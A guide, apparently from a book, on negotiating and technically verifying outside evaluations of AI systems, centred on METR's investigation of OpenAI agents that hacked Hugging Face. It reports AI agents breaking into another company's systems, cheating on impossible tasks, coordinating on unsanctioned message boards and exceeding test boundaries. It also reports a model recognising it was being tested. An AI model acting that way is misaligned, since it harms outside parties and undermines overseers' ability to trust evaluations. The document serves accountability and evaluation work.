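Few laws give an outside evaluator the right to inspect an AI product, and safe harbors for researchers are still rare, so the evaluator and the provider usually agree on terms in a contract. Those terms determine what the evaluator can learn and how much of it they can share. Most of these contracts are private, but one of the fullest public accounts comes from METR, which sent two staff members and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, to OpenAI's offices after the company's agents hacked Hugging Face.

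### Scope and time

An evaluator can ask to follow the evidence wherever it leads, or agree to answer a fixed list of questions. A provider is more likely to accept a list, but it then helps to decide what nobody will ask. On July 29, 2026, METR and OpenAI agreed on seven questions:

1. Which models took part, and did OpenAI mean to release any of them?
2. What instructions had the agents received?
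3. What did the agents do, and in what order?
4. How did they reason about it?
5. Did they try to hide their actions?
6. Did they work together?
7. Did the test they were taking contribute to their misconduct?

METR had published close equivalents of the first six the day before. OpenAI asked for the seventh, which could shift some of the blame from its agents to the test. It was still worth asking, because the test's makers estimated that about 30–40% of its tasks were impossible, and METR found that impossible tasks led agents to look for ways to cheat.

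The agreement excluded how training had produced the behaviour, whether it was part of a wider pattern, how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked, how far the break-in had gone, and whether the planned repairs were adequate. OpenAI also set the period under review, June 26 to July 13. Agents had been using unsanctioned message boards in training since May and continued to compromise OpenAI's own systems after July 13. The end date was reasonable for the attack on Hugging Face, because the transcripts confirmed that the agents lost access to its systems then. But readers can't use METR's report to judge whether OpenAI has fixed the problem.

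Buyers face the same choice on a smaller scale. If a vendor offers to discuss one wrong discharge letter, the hospital should ask it to cover earlier errors of the same kind and the repair as well.

METR's team planned to spend two days at OpenAI. It then wrote a private report with questions about how OpenAI had put the data together, and OpenAI invited it back for two more days. In a second report, the team pointed out that the data were incomplete, which led to a third visit in mid-August. METR substantially revised its findings both times. OpenAI could have refused these extra visits, so an evaluator that has less goodwill from the company should negotiate a contractual right to return, or at least to request more data after a first draft.

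### Versions, settings and data

The contract should name the exact version under test and require the provider to keep it available. METR couldn't query the main model in the Hugging Face attack, because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the incident. A hospital can ask its vendor to freeze the version during a trial and to give notice of later changes.

OpenAI's *A shared playbook for trustworthy third party evaluations* (2026) recommends different test settings for claims about what a model can do at its best, how well safeguards resist attack, and how models compare. Results depend heavily on the harness, the software that lets a model use tools, keep notes and retry failed steps. Testing what a model can do at its best requires the strongest realistic harness. To compare models, the tester should hold the tasks, scoring and budget constant, and use the same harness or set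 of harnesses for all of them. A test of safeguards should use the skill and resources of the attacker the provider claims to resist.

A small budget of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) can make a model look weaker than it is. In one of UK AISI's hacking tests, raising the budget from 10 million to 100 million tokens improved performance by up to 59%, and performance was still rising at 100 million. If a contract caps the budget, the tester can report only what the model did within the cap.

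OpenAI also wants reports to explain how testers checked for distortions such as cheating, refusals, faulty tasks and questions the model had already seen. Some of these checks require access that the contract has to grant. For example, Apollo Research put GPT-5.5 in a situation where a high score might lead to restrictions on the model, and the model still answered correctly. But in 52% of the samples, its reasoning text showed clear signs that it suspected a test. Without access to that text, testers would have found the result more reassuring than they should have.

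The playbook asks testers who measure the abilities of OpenAI's models to run at least a baseline through Codex, the company's coding tool. This is a sensible minimum because many customers use Codex, but testers should keep the right to use other harnesses.

The evaluator also needs to know who selects the data and how. OpenAI first gave METR about 285 transcripts, found by searching for signs of the break-in. That method could miss agents that had contributed in other ways. For the third visit, OpenAI searched for every agent that had used the main message board and supplied 1,196 transcripts, some of them already in the first set. METR then took 100 random messages from the board and looked for the transcript of the agent that had written each one. It concluded that its total of about 1,300 transcripts covered the agents behind well over 95% of the relevant activity.

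A hospital can check a vendor's incident log in much the same way, by taking 100 random complaints that hospitals sent to the vendor and looking for them in the log. If all 100 are there, the hospital can be 95% confident that fewer than about 3% of such complaints are missing.

### Interviews, place of work and payment

METR's team asked to speak to the researchers investigating the incident, and interviewed nine of them in some depth. Evaluators should try to choose the interviewees themselves and to speak to them without a manager present. If the provider chooses, the evaluator may hear only from people who have little to say about what went wrong.

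Providers often prefer evaluators to work on their premises, because the data never leave the building. But the evaluator then can't return to the evidence while writing. METR added some examples to its report after leaving OpenAI and had to warn readers that it couldn't confirm their details. An evaluator who works on site should finish the draft there or arrange a day to check it against the evidence.

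Developers can pay outside testers with money or with free use of their models. OpenAI offers compensation to all its outside testers and never makes it depend on the results, according to its *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025). Some testers decline. METR took no fee for the investigation but accepted free use of OpenAI's models, worth about $400,000 over the six days.

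METR needed this help because it used GPT-5.6 Sol to read the transcripts, many of which ran to millions of tokens. OpenAI also raised the model's rate limit from 40 million to 400 million tokens a minute. If the average transcript had 5 million tokens, one pass through all 1,300 would take nearly three hours at the old limit and 16 minutes at the new one. On a two-day visit, this lets the team ask many more questions about the whole collection.

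However, about 5% of the agents in the attack ran on GPT-5.6 Sol, so METR relied on a model to analyse misconduct that the same model had taken part in. The team found that the model made mistakes and often adopted the viewpoint of the agent whose transcript it was reading. They saw no case of it lying but weren't confident that they would have noticed. Another developer's model could have checked the analysis, but OpenAI would hardly want to send its transcripts to a competitor. An open model running on OpenAI's own computers would avoid that problem.

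### Confidentiality, redaction and publication

OpenAI has published excerpts from its agreements with pre-release testers. In one excerpt, the company's confidential information includes the tester's own results and the terms of the agreement. Testers may use their results for non-commercial research but need OpenAI's written approval before publishing anything. OpenAI describes this as a review for confidentiality and factual accuracy, but the excerpts don't limit the grounds on which it can refuse approval.

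The terms in another excerpt are less restrictive. The duty of confidence ends after two years, except for trade secrets, and researchers may publish non-commercial findings about any version that OpenAI has released to the public. A researcher who finds a fault before release could therefore look for it again in the released version and publish that finding. This wouldn't work if OpenAI had changed the model before release, or under an agreement that requires approval for every publication.

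These contracts fit poorly with OpenAI's own playbook, which recommends that reports describe the tested system, the tasks, the budget and the methods, "subject to any security or confidentiality concerns". Under the stricter excerpt, a tester would need approval to publish these details. Testers could ask OpenAI to list them in the contract as information they may always publish.

For the Hugging Face investigation, METR and Redwood got permission at the outset to give a general description of the work's scope and terms, but OpenAI could redact any other non-public information. METR's private report quoted more than 100 passages of the agents' reasoning. OpenAI, citing intellectual property, allowed only 30 verbatim excerpts in the public version. METR paraphrased some of the others and labeled them as paraphrases. Readers can't check these against the original wording, so they have to rely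 on METR's interpretation, and METR was sometimes unsure what the agents had meant. A hundred short excerpts are far too few to train a copy of a model, so OpenAI was presumably worried about what the excerpts would reveal about its methods.

OpenAI also commented on the draft, and in response METR made corrections and changed the draft's structure, emphasis and tone. A provider can use such comments to correct errors, but also to soften criticism without removing any facts. The contract could limit the provider's comments to errors and secrets, or let the evaluator publish the comments.

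Before the work starts, the two sides should decide what happens if they disagree. They could set a deadline for comments, after which the evaluator may publish. They could also let the provider attach a reply, or ask a neutral expert to rule on disputed redactions. METR and OpenAI, for example, tried to agree on wording to describe each redaction. If they couldn't agree, METR could still use a statement at the top of the report to show that something important was missing. In the end, METR stated that OpenAI had made no important redactions beyond those marked in the text.

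A hospital or employer that is only deciding whether to buy a product may not need the right to publish. But it needs to be free to warn its staff and patients about a fault and to report it to regulators and its insurer. It may also want the contract to let it answer questions from other customers, so that they can learn from its experience.

### Whether the investigation was independent

METR also acknowledges that its work depends on good relationships with AI companies, and that its investigators knew they might discourage companies from inviting outsiders after future incidents. The investigators say this affected judgment calls in drafting, editing and negotiating redactions, but they stand by their substantive conclusions on the seven questions. Readers can't tell which passages were affected.

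A critic could argue from METR's own account that its investigation of OpenAI wasn't independent. OpenAI set the dates, approved the questions, selected the data, supplied the model used to analyse it and could remove non-public facts. It also kept its safeguards and repairs out of scope. METR took no fee, but it wanted future access and admits that this influenced it. OpenAI published its own report on the same day. METR hadn't seen that report and had no mandate to check it, but readers could easily assume that each report confirmed the other.

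METR replies that the exercise "sets an excellent precedent" for outside investigations. OpenAI brought METR in while its own inquiry was still running, shared more than a thousand unredacted transcripts and supplied more data when METR found gaps. The public had a detailed account, unflattering to OpenAI, about six weeks after the attack. The non-profit Protect Democracy's *Complaint* (2026), filed in a lawsuit over government secrecy, cites the two reports as an example of the prompt disclosure that AI safety needs.

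METR drew its own conclusions from raw evidence, so its answers to the seven questions deserve considerable trust. It had much less independence in choosing its subject and its final wording. Other providers may now find it harder to refuse such an investigation, but they can cite this one as a precedent for excluding their safeguards and repairs. The next investigators should therefore ask for more than METR got, starting with the repairs.

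### The security risks of each kind of access

Providers have security reasons for some of the terms they demand, and an evaluator who knows which risks a request creates can negotiate better. In May 2026 RUSI published a matrix that rates these risks for closed general models, based on three workshops and consultations with 39 experts. Google, which supported the project, is also one of the companies that decide how much access to give.

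The matrix covers eight risks. Someone could steal a model (directly or by training a copy on its outputs), reconstruct the methods behind it, manipulate it, bypass its safeguards, or use it to cause harm. Information could also leak by accident, someone could steal an evaluator's login, or access could continue after it should have ended. RUSI rates a risk as high if the access is a primary means of causing the harm, medium if it helps substantially, and low if it contributes only indirectly.

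| Kind of access | High risk | Medium risk | Low risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Querying the model and seeing its outputs or reasoning text | Bypassed safeguards | Theft, harmful use, stolen logins, lingering access | Reconstruction, accidental leaks |
| Reading weights, activations or architecture | Theft, accidental leaks | Reconstruction, bypassed safeguards, harmful use, stolen logins | None |
| Changing weights, activations or safeguards | Manipulation, bypassed safeguards, harmful use, lingering access | Theft, accidental leaks, stolen logins | None |
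| Settings, such as system prompts | None | Bypassed safeguards, accidental leaks, stolen logins, lingering access | Manipulation |
| Training data | Reconstruction, accidental leaks | Manipulation, harmful use, stolen logins | Bypassed safeguards |
| Test data and results | Accidental leaks | Reconstruction, bypassed safeguards, stolen logins | Manipulation, harmful use |
| Connected tools and networks | Lingering access | Bypassed safeguards | None |
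| The computers that run the model | Stolen logins, lingering access | Theft, manipulation, harmful use, accidental leaks | Reconstruction, bypassed safeguards |

RUSI concludes that permission to change a model's internals is the riskiest kind of access, which fits the ratings. Its conclusion that querying and test results carry the lowest overall risk fits less well, because querying has a high rating and access to settings does not. RUSI calls the ratings indicative and acknowledges that some of the threats are hypothetical. The ratings also don't show how likely a leak is or how much damage it would do.

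The matrix is most useful for matching safeguards to a request. If a hospital asks for a vendor's test results, the main risk is an accidental leak, and limiting access to a short list of named readers and storing the results securely should address most of that risk. If the vendor raises concerns about model theft, the hospital can point out that the matrix has no theft rating for test results. RUSI notes elsewhere that training and test data could help someone trying to copy a model, but it does not say that the data would be enough on their own.

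RUSI's proposed safeguards are technical, procedural and contractual. A developer can guard against theft by providing a workspace from which nobody can export data, or by using secure computing methods, and both sides can log sessions, screen staff and agree to destroy data afterwards. To guard against reconstruction of the model, the developer can limit each evaluator to what the task requires, and the contract can forbid collecting outputs to train a copy. Hardware security keys and a prior check of the evaluator's own security protect logins. Access should expire automatically. For dangerous abilities, RUSI suggests vetting evaluators and requiring them to report findings to the developer within a fixed number of hours. In return, the developer could promise not to sue over good-faith research.

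Some of these safeguards make it harder to do or defend an evaluation. An evaluator who has destroyed the data can't answer a later challenge to the findings. The two sides could instead leave a sealed copy with a neutral party. RUSI also proposes non-compete clauses. Few organisations do this work, so these clauses could be a serious problem if they stopped an evaluator from working for other developers. A promise not to use one developer's secrets when working for another would be enough.

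The matrix focuses on what people might do with access and leaves out misbehaviour by the model. In August 2026 OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testers had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. Testers often run such tests with reduced safeguards. A contract for these tests should state who must contain the model, who can stop the test, whom to notify and who pays for any damage.

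### Testing agreements with the US government

Government testers can get access that private evaluators rarely do. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department's standards agency, NIST, has agreements with five developers. It signed the first two, with Anthropic and OpenAI, in August 2024 and has since renegotiated them to reflect the Trump administration's priorities, as MeriTalk reports. NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing* announced the other three, with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, in May 2026.

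By then CAISI had completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. Developers frequently supply versions with reduced or no safeguards. The agreements allow testing before and after release, including in classified facilities, and experts from other agencies can take part. The announcement doesn't specify who may publish the results or what happens if CAISI and a developer disagree. METR has told its readers at least part of the answer to both questions for its own evaluations.

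A separate arrangement for government access has led to a lawsuit. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) explains that an executive order of June 2, 2026, told officials to design a voluntary framework under which developers can give the government early access to their most capable models for up to 30 days, under confidentiality and security conditions. Protect Democracy describes this access as exclusive until the developer shares the model with others. If so, private evaluators may get access later and have less time to test the model before release.

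The White House announced in August that the framework was complete but wouldn't reveal its contents. On September 1, Protect Democracy sued four federal bodies under the Freedom of Information Act. It asked for the text of the framework, the participants, the terms and the legal authority, and for similar information about a government clearinghouse for software flaws. It did not ask for classified tests or CAISI's agreements. *Uncovering the Trump administration's secret rules for AI model release* (Allen, 2026) explains that the group favours rigorous testing and objects to the secrecy around it.

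Protect Democracy argues that a rule affecting which models reach the public amounts to regulation, even if the government calls it voluntary. It also argues that neither Congress nor the courts can check rules they haven't seen, and that independent evaluators can't tell whether the government already tests for failures like those in the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators may therefore repeat the government's tests or assume it has covered something it hasn't.

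On October 30 the government refused to release any of the 30 records it had found, which total 60 pages. Bot Mutiny's *White House Withholds All 30 Records on Its AI Pre-Release Review Framework* (2026) summarises the reasons. The government withheld the seven-page framework partly on national security grounds. Another 28 records identify "trusted partners" who may use a model before its release. The government says it derived these names from confidential customer lists, a commercial reason for secrecy. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* notes that the refusal came despite an agreement with Protect Democracy in September.

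The national security exemption applies to classified information, but according to the complaint, an official acknowledged in August that the framework was unclassified. The government may have classified it since. Bot Mutiny had found no court ruling by November 6.

Attackers could exploit the details of some security tests, so the government has good reason to keep those details secret. Rules about who may comment on a report or how long a test lasts seem harder to exploit. Until such terms are public, an evaluator should give little weight to a provider's statement that the government has tested its model, unless the provider can show what the government tested and what it found.

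### When to decline and when to state a limit

An evaluator can accept many restrictions as long as readers know about them, but not ones that would make the finding misleading even with a warning, or that would leave the evaluator with no acceptable way to proceed.

| Subject | State a limit if | Decline if |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | The provider chose the dates or excluded related incidents, safeguards or repairs | The provider will present the finding as covering matters it excluded |
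| Time | There was no time to follow up on gaps | There isn't enough time to answer even the main question |
| Version | The tested version or its settings differ from those in use | The provider won't identify the version but wants a conclusion about the product |
| Data and interviews | The provider selected them and the evaluator couldn't check for gaps | The provider knowingly withholds evidence that would change the answer |
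| Place of work | The evaluator couldn't recheck the evidence after leaving | The evaluator can't keep even notes to support the finding |
| Payment | The provider paid a fee or supplied credits or tools | Payment depends on the result |
| Security | Safeguards prevented some of the tests | The evaluator can't contain the model or protect the data |
| Confidentiality | Some of the evidence is secret | The contract forbids reports that the law requires or warnings to people in danger |
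| Review | The provider could redact facts or asked for changes in tone | The provider can rewrite conclusions and publish them under the evaluator's name |
| Publication | The provider could have blocked the report or some of its conclusions | The provider can quote favourable parts while the evaluator must stay silent |
| Future access | The evaluator hopes to work with the provider again | The provider makes future access depend on a favourable finding |
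| The terms themselves | The evaluator can describe them only in general | The evaluator can't tell readers who set the scope, who paid or who could change the report |

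## Testing a system while its details stay hidden

A contract can forbid an evaluator from copying a model and a provider from keeping the test questions, but each side then has to trust the other to comply. Some technical methods reduce the need for that trust. The best of them let the two organisations run a test together without the evaluator seeing the model or the provider seeing the questions.

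### Why both sides have secrets

Providers worry about theft, which RUSI's matrix rates as high risk whenever outsiders can read a model's weights. Evaluators worry that the provider will train on the test questions, either on purpose or because logged requests end up in the next training run. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) adds that a developer who knows the questions could train a model to hide an ability or behave safely only on those tasks.

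*Double Blind Evals* (Trask, Messing and colleagues, 2026) cites research that found strong evidence of leaked test data in about half of 31 models. Evaluators who test a model through the provider's ordinary interface reveal every question to the provider. They could avoid this by running the model on their own computers, but Trask and colleagues know of no developer that has handed over a frontier model's weights for this purpose.

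Hospitals have a similar problem because their test cases are patients' records. MLCommons, an industry consortium that publishes AI tests, runs MedPerf, a platform that tests medical models on such records without them leaving the hospital.

| Method | Keeps the weights from the evaluator | Keeps the questions from the provider | What the evaluator must trust |
|---|---|---|---|
| Supervised testing on the provider's premises | Yes | Hardly | The provider's staff and machines |
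| Secure enclave | Yes | Yes | The chip's maker and all the software inside |
| Zero-knowledge proof | Yes | No | The cryptography and the program that checks the proof |
| Statistical fingerprint | No, the best ones need a copy of the model | Not needed, since ordinary questions will do | The copy used for comparison |

### Supervised testing on the provider's premises

The least technical method is to test the model in the provider's building while its staff watch. The weights stay there, but the evaluator's questions pass through machines the provider controls. The two sides can use a computer with no network connection and wipe its disk afterwards. Even then, the evaluator has to trust that the provider loaded the right model and didn't tamper with the machine. The cost is mostly travel and staff time.

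In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations*, Tlaie and Farrell (2025) call on-site work "the preferred but currently unfeasible format" and recommend combining technical, physical and legal safeguards. The 2026 visits to OpenAI included no tests of the main model, so they don't show whether on-site testing has become practical.

### How a secure enclave works

A secure enclave is a sealed-off part of a computer that runs programs on data the computer's operator can't read. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip uses them to sign statements. The manufacturer also publishes certificates, so anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. The chip encrypts everything in the enclave's memory with a temporary key, which it destroys when the enclave stops.

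In the design by Trask and colleagues, a test has five steps:

1. Either side rents a machine with an enclave and starts it. That side can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
2. As each layer of software loads, the machine computes a hash, a short code that changes if anything in the software changes. The chip signs the hashes. This signed record is an attestation.
3. The provider and the evaluator each compare the hashes with those of the software they agreed on. If the source code is public, anyone can rebuild it and should get the same hashes.
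4. The provider sends in the encrypted weights and the evaluator sends in the encrypted questions. The enclave runs only code that both have approved.
5. The enclave runs the test, releases the result to whichever side the two have chosen, or to both, and shuts down.

Approving the code is hard because the code may also be secret. The program that runs a model can reveal the model's design, and the program that scores the answers can reveal the test. Each side can therefore black out parts of its code, while a tool confirms that the hidden parts use only approved functions, none of which can send data out.

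An enclave could also let an evaluator examine a model's activations without receiving its weights. The provider would worry that the evaluator's code might copy the weights into the result, but limiting the result's size would largely prevent this. A model with 8 billion parameters takes up about 4 gigabytes even at four bits per parameter, while a page of test results takes up a few kilobytes.

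### Enclave tests so far

In 2024 OpenMined, a non-profit that develops privacy software, ran a pilot with Anthropic and the UK institute. They tested GPT-2, an old and freely available model, on five rows of a biology dataset, so the pilot tried out the procedure without protecting anything valuable.

Schnabl, Hugenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Attestable Audits*, tested Llama-3.1-8B, an open model with 8 billion parameters, on 500 prompts from each of three benchmarks. Their enclave had no GPU, the type of chip that normally runs large models, so it produced 1.84 tokens a second, against 202 on an ordinary GPU. Producing 100,000 tokens therefore cost $5.80 instead of $0.12. Most of this difference came from doing without a GPU, and the enclave itself only about doubled the cost. The researchers also had to compress the model to fit the enclave's memory, so the audit results don't fully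 apply to the original. The compressed model scored 51.4% on a test of general knowledge, while the uncompressed model on the GPU scored 58.9%.

Newer GPUs have built-in enclave features, which remove most of the slowdown. In *Confidential LLM Inference*, Chrapek and Copik (2025) measured a 4–8% loss of speed on Nvidia's H100. In *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, Asad and Grunseid (2026) found that the later B200 lost 1–3% of its speed with careful configuration but 30–40% with standard software. Asad and Grunseid both work for a confidential-computing company, so they have an interest in the lower figure.

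In November 2026 Trask and colleagues reported what they believe is the first test to protect both one organisation's commercial model and another's secret questions. Google supplied Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite, one of its older and lighter models, and ran it on a single H100. The questions came from a set that MLCommons had never shown to any model, and covered subjects such as weapons, cyberattacks and self-harm. Staff at AVERI, Brundage's institute, decrypted and judged the answers. Singapore's AI safety institute ran a similar test with its own questions. The paper includes no scores or running times, and its overhead figure of under 5% comes from Nvidia. Legal agreements and code review delayed the work more than computation did.

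The pilot also required more trust in Google than intended. AVERI accepted that it couldn't inspect all of the code, because rewriting the model's software with open-source parts would have taken too much engineering. Outsiders also can't rebuild an exact copy of the enclave's operating system, and a Google service signs and verifies the attestation. An enclave is meant to protect the questions even from a hostile cloud company, but in this test Google owned the model, ran the cloud and checked the attestation. A different cloud company could have taken over the last two roles.

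Model size is another obstacle. An H100 GPU has 80 gigabytes of memory, so a model with a trillion parameters, at one byte each, would need at least 13 of them. Trask and colleagues say their next step is to run tests on linked groups of GPUs.

### How enclaves fail

Researchers have repeatedly found ways to attack enclave hardware, for example by inferring secrets from a chip's timing or power use. noze's *Zero-knowledge proofs over inference* reports that Nvidia's white paper on the H100 excludes "sophisticated physical attacks" from the chip's protection. This matters if the enclave is in the provider's data centre, where its staff can touch the machine. Schnabl and colleagues suggest running the same audit on several makers' enclaves, so that readers can choose which maker to trust. But a flaw in any one enclave could then leak the weights or the questions.

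Software has caused more trouble lately. *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference* (Miller, 2026) describes break-ins at two companies that use enclaves to keep customers' prompts private. One had left a server in a developer mode that bypassed the protection. At the other, the attackers used a flaw in software inside the enclave, although the hardware was working as designed. Miller knows of only one professional audit of this kind of software, and admits that four volunteer reviews, including his own, missed a weakness in a third company's encryption. Someone competent still has to review the code, because an attestation only identifies which code ran.

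### Zero-knowledge proofs

A zero-knowledge proof uses mathematics instead of special hardware to show that a computation was correct without revealing its secret inputs. The provider first publishes a commitment, a code that locks in the model's weights without disclosing them. For each answer, the provider expresses the model's calculation as a large set of equations and produces a file showing that the committed weights satisfy them. The evaluator's program checks the file at unpredictable points, where a false calculation would almost certainly fail.

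This protects only the provider's secrets. The provider's computers have to read a question to answer it and prove the answer, so an evaluator who wants to keep questions secret needs an enclave as well, or new questions for every test.

For years such proofs were far too slow for large models. In *Verifiable evaluations of machine learning models using zkSNARKs* (2024), South, Camuto and colleagues showed how to bundle the proofs for a whole test into a certificate of the model's score. But proving each token from a language model with only 250,000 parameters took 2,781 seconds, or 46 minutes. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (2026) reports that zkLLM, another 2024 system, took 388 seconds to prove an answer from a model with 7 billion parameters.

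In November 2026 Anthropic and academic collaborators released FlashProve, a prototype that can prove which AI model answered a request. It works on Llama 4 Maverick, which has 400 billion parameters and uses about 17 billion of them for each token. *Anthropic open-sources FlashProve, its provable inference prototype for MoE models* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that one H100 proves about 110 tokens a second. The one-time commitment takes 39 minutes and covers roughly 16 million requests. A proof for 1,024 tokens takes up about 19 megabytes, and an ordinary processor can check it in 17 seconds. *Anthropic’s FlashProve can prove which AI model really answered you* (Constantin, 2026) notes that the only earlier proof of this model took 14.3 hours for 1,000 tokens. Proving still takes about 72 times as much GPU time as running the model normally, and 94 times at the heaviest load tested.

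Solberg (2026) points out in *Sable*, which presents a competing system, that by default each FlashProve proof checks only a single token, the most likely one to follow the text so far. FlashProve proves a version of the model that calculates in whole numbers, and this version's top choice differs from the usual model's at 6.8% of positions in one set of texts and 9.4% in another. If the differences were independent, even the lower rate would leave less than 1 chance in 1,000 that the two versions agree throughout a 100-token reply. So a provider would have to serve customers the whole-number version or accept a looser check of each token, which FlashProve offers as an option. Anthropic also won't promise that the paper, the machine-checked protocol and the running code match exactly.

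Solberg's own system, Sable, proves every token of a reply, including the model's random choices. For a model with 32 billion parameters and 4,096 tokens of text, a proof takes 92.5 seconds on one GPU and costs 6.4 cents. At that price, proving the 300,000 summaries that Pieces would need for its advertised error rate would cost about $19,000, though somebody would still have to judge whether each summary was right. However, each proof reveals a little about the weights, because Sable's proofs are not zero-knowledge. About 20,000 proofs would reveal enough to expose a closed model, so for now Sable suits only open models.

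In *FlashProve-Next*, Song (2026) checks a random sample of calculations to try to prove the output of the model customers actually use, rather than the whole-number substitute. At the default setting, a provider could skip just under half of the computation and still pass. Lowering that share to a tenth makes a proof take about 6.6 times as much work.

### Is the tested model the one customers get?

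A provider could pass a test with one model and then serve customers another. Anthropic's *Progress on provable inference for large language models* (2026) notes that a company that routes requests between models might swap in a cheaper one, or an attacker might tamper with the replies.

Statistical fingerprints are the least demanding check. *API-TAIL* (2026), from the company TokenRhythm Technologies, describes one that needs only the text of the replies from the provider. The evaluator runs its own copy of the advertised model and calculates how improbable each reply would be if that model had written it. Honest providers use different settings, which shift all the scores together, so the method corrects for that shift. It then counts the replies that still look unusual and compares the count with a threshold set from honest use.

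An audit of 200 requests costs less than 16 cents, not counting two to eight minutes of GPU time. Across 26 services that appeared honest, the highest false-alarm rate was 6.9%. When a different model wrote 10% of the replies, the method detected the substitution at least 69% of the time in 13 of 16 settings. It never detected it in one setting, where the substitute was the previous release of the same model, on its developer's own platform. When that release wrote 25% of the replies, the method detected it only 7% of the time.

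This method requires the advertised model's weights, so it works for a vendor that says it uses an open model, but not for one that says it uses GPT-6 Astra. For closed models, evaluators can compare the style of the answers. *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations* (2026) describes a tool that tells 42 model versions apart with over 95% accuracy after eight questions. The paper also cites research concluding that such methods don't reliably detect subtle model swaps.

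Zero-knowledge proofs give much stronger evidence, and a provider wouldn't have to prove every reply. South and colleagues suggest letting customers challenge replies after the fact. If a provider secretly used another model for 1% of its replies, 300 random challenges would have a 95% chance of including at least one. At 72 times the normal computation, proving 300 out of a million replies of similar length would add only about 2% to the provider's computing. The provider would have to lock its record of every reply before learning which ones it must prove.

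Enclaves can also show that each reply comes from the audited model. In the design by Schnabl and colleagues, every reply carries a signature that links it to that model and its score. For this to work, the provider must serve its customers from enclaves, which few do today, although Miller reports that OpenAI said in November it was testing such a service. Enclaves are more practical for large models because their overhead has so far been lower, but proofs are better for evaluators who don't trust the chip makers.

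### What a verified result leaves open

All of these methods verify a computation, and South and colleagues note that such a certificate is "only as useful as the evaluation itself." An enclave could have truthfully certified Epic's figures for its first sepsis model, even though those figures relied on an imprecise definition of sepsis. Keeping test questions secret makes a bad test harder to spot, because readers can't examine them. The evaluator can partly make up for this by publishing a few sample questions and retiring them from the test.

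A provider can also run a genuine test many times and publish only the best result. Trask and colleagues cite a leading developer that tried 27 private versions of a model on a public leaderboard and then published the top scorer. Schnabl and colleagues propose entering audit results in a public log, which would help if the rules required an entry for every run, including failed ones.

Claims about training data mostly can't be verified while the system's details stay hidden. *zkLLMPoT* (2026) reports early work on proofs about training, with proving times of 16 to 131 seconds for a 512-token sample on models of up to 13 billion parameters. Even a complete proof that a model learned from certain files wouldn't replace the licences and consent forms for those files.

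A proof about one model also reveals nothing about a more capable one kept elsewhere. An auditor looking for hidden systems has to examine the company's computers, spending and staff. The highest AI Assurance Levels depend on both such inspection and tamper-evident tools. Encryption cannot replace an interview with the engineer who knew about a fault. An enclave could count the severe errors in a vendor's incident log without revealing any customer's name, but the vendor would still decide what went into the log.

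### Refusals that these methods answer

If a provider refuses a test because someone might steal the weights, either an enclave or a zero-knowledge proof resolves most of the objection. If the evaluator won't send its questions or patients' records to the provider, only the enclave helps. A provider that wants to hide its model's design has a better case for refusing, because the proofs by South and colleagues reveal the general type of model, and Trask and colleagues leave better concealment of the design to later work.

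None of these methods helps a provider that fears the result will end up in court. A signed record of a bad result is stronger evidence than an evaluator's notes, because the provider can hardly dispute which model ran or what it scored. Schnabl and colleagues suggest that a self-driving car's operator could use such a record after an accident to show that the car was running a properly audited model, but an injured passenger could also use it if the model had done badly in the audit. Sending the result to only one side wouldn't keep it out of discovery.

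An evaluator can offer an enclave test to find out why a provider is refusing access. These tests are still new and take months of legal and engineering work, so a small vendor may decline one because of the effort. But if a large provider cites the risk of theft, and then also refuses a test in which the weights stay encrypted and the evaluator pays for the work, it is probably more worried about the result than about theft.

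## Combining the evidence and writing the finding

Few buyers will get an enclave test or a cryptographic proof. Most evaluators end up with a vendor's statement, a certificate, the results of some tests of their own, and one or two refused requests for information. Their conclusion must be no stronger than that evidence allows.

A hypothetical hospital receives 200,000 patient messages a year. A vendor offers it a tool that drafts replies for nurses to check before sending. The vendor says fewer than 1 draft in 1,000 is harmful, holds an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate for its management system, and refuses to show its training data. The hospital counts a draft as harmful if following it could injure the patient or delay necessary care.

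The hospital should first settle what it has to decide and which results would change that decision. The UK AI Security Institute reports that its French counterpart, INESIA, gives similar advice to evaluators with limited time and access. The hospital is deciding whether to buy the tool, so the rate of harmful drafts matters most.

### How far each piece of evidence moves the odds

The odds of a claim are the chance that it is true divided by the chance that it is false. By Bayes' rule, each new piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how likely that evidence would be if the claim were true, divided by how likely it would be if the claim were false.

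Suppose the hospital starts at even odds that the vendor's claim is true. A vendor would make this claim with probability 0.95 if it were true and 0.70 if it were false. It might make a false claim because it has never measured the rate or defines harm narrowly. The vendor's statement multiplies the odds by 0.95/0.70, or 1.36, which raises the probability from 50% to only 58%.

The hospital then runs 1,000 past messages through the tool, and its clinicians find no harmful drafts. Suppose the true rate of harmful drafts is 0.05% if the claim is true and 0.3% if it is false. The chance of 1,000 clean drafts is 0.9995^1000, or 61%, in the first case and 0.997^1000, or 5%, in the second. The tests multiply the odds that the claim is true by about 12, to 16.6, which raises its probability to 94%.

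These inputs are illustrative. Nobody has measured how often vendors of such tools make false claims, so the hospital should check how much the answer depends on its guesses. Each row below changes one thing.

| Change | Probability that the claim is true |
|---|---|
| None | 94% |
| The hospital starts at 20% instead of 50% | 81% |
| Vendors make the claim equally often whether or not it is true | 92% |
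| The rate is 0.15% if the claim is false | 79% |
| Any rate up to 0.1% is equally likely if the claim is true, and any from 0.1% to 0.3% if it is false | 84% |
| Clinicians notice only half of the harmful drafts | 83% |
| Clinicians find one harmful draft in the 1,000 | 73% |

Once the hospital has its test results, the vendor's statement hardly matters. The assumed rate for a false claim matters much more, because 1,000 tests can't easily distinguish a rate just below 0.1% from one just above it. By the 3/*n* rule, the tests alone show only that the rate is probably below 0.3%. The 94% is higher than that rule seems to justify because the calculation includes only two possible rates and none between them.

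A sceptic could also make several of these changes at once. If they start at 20%, assume a rate of 0.15% if the claim is false, and assume that clinicians miss half of the harmful drafts, the same clean tests raise the probability to only 36%.

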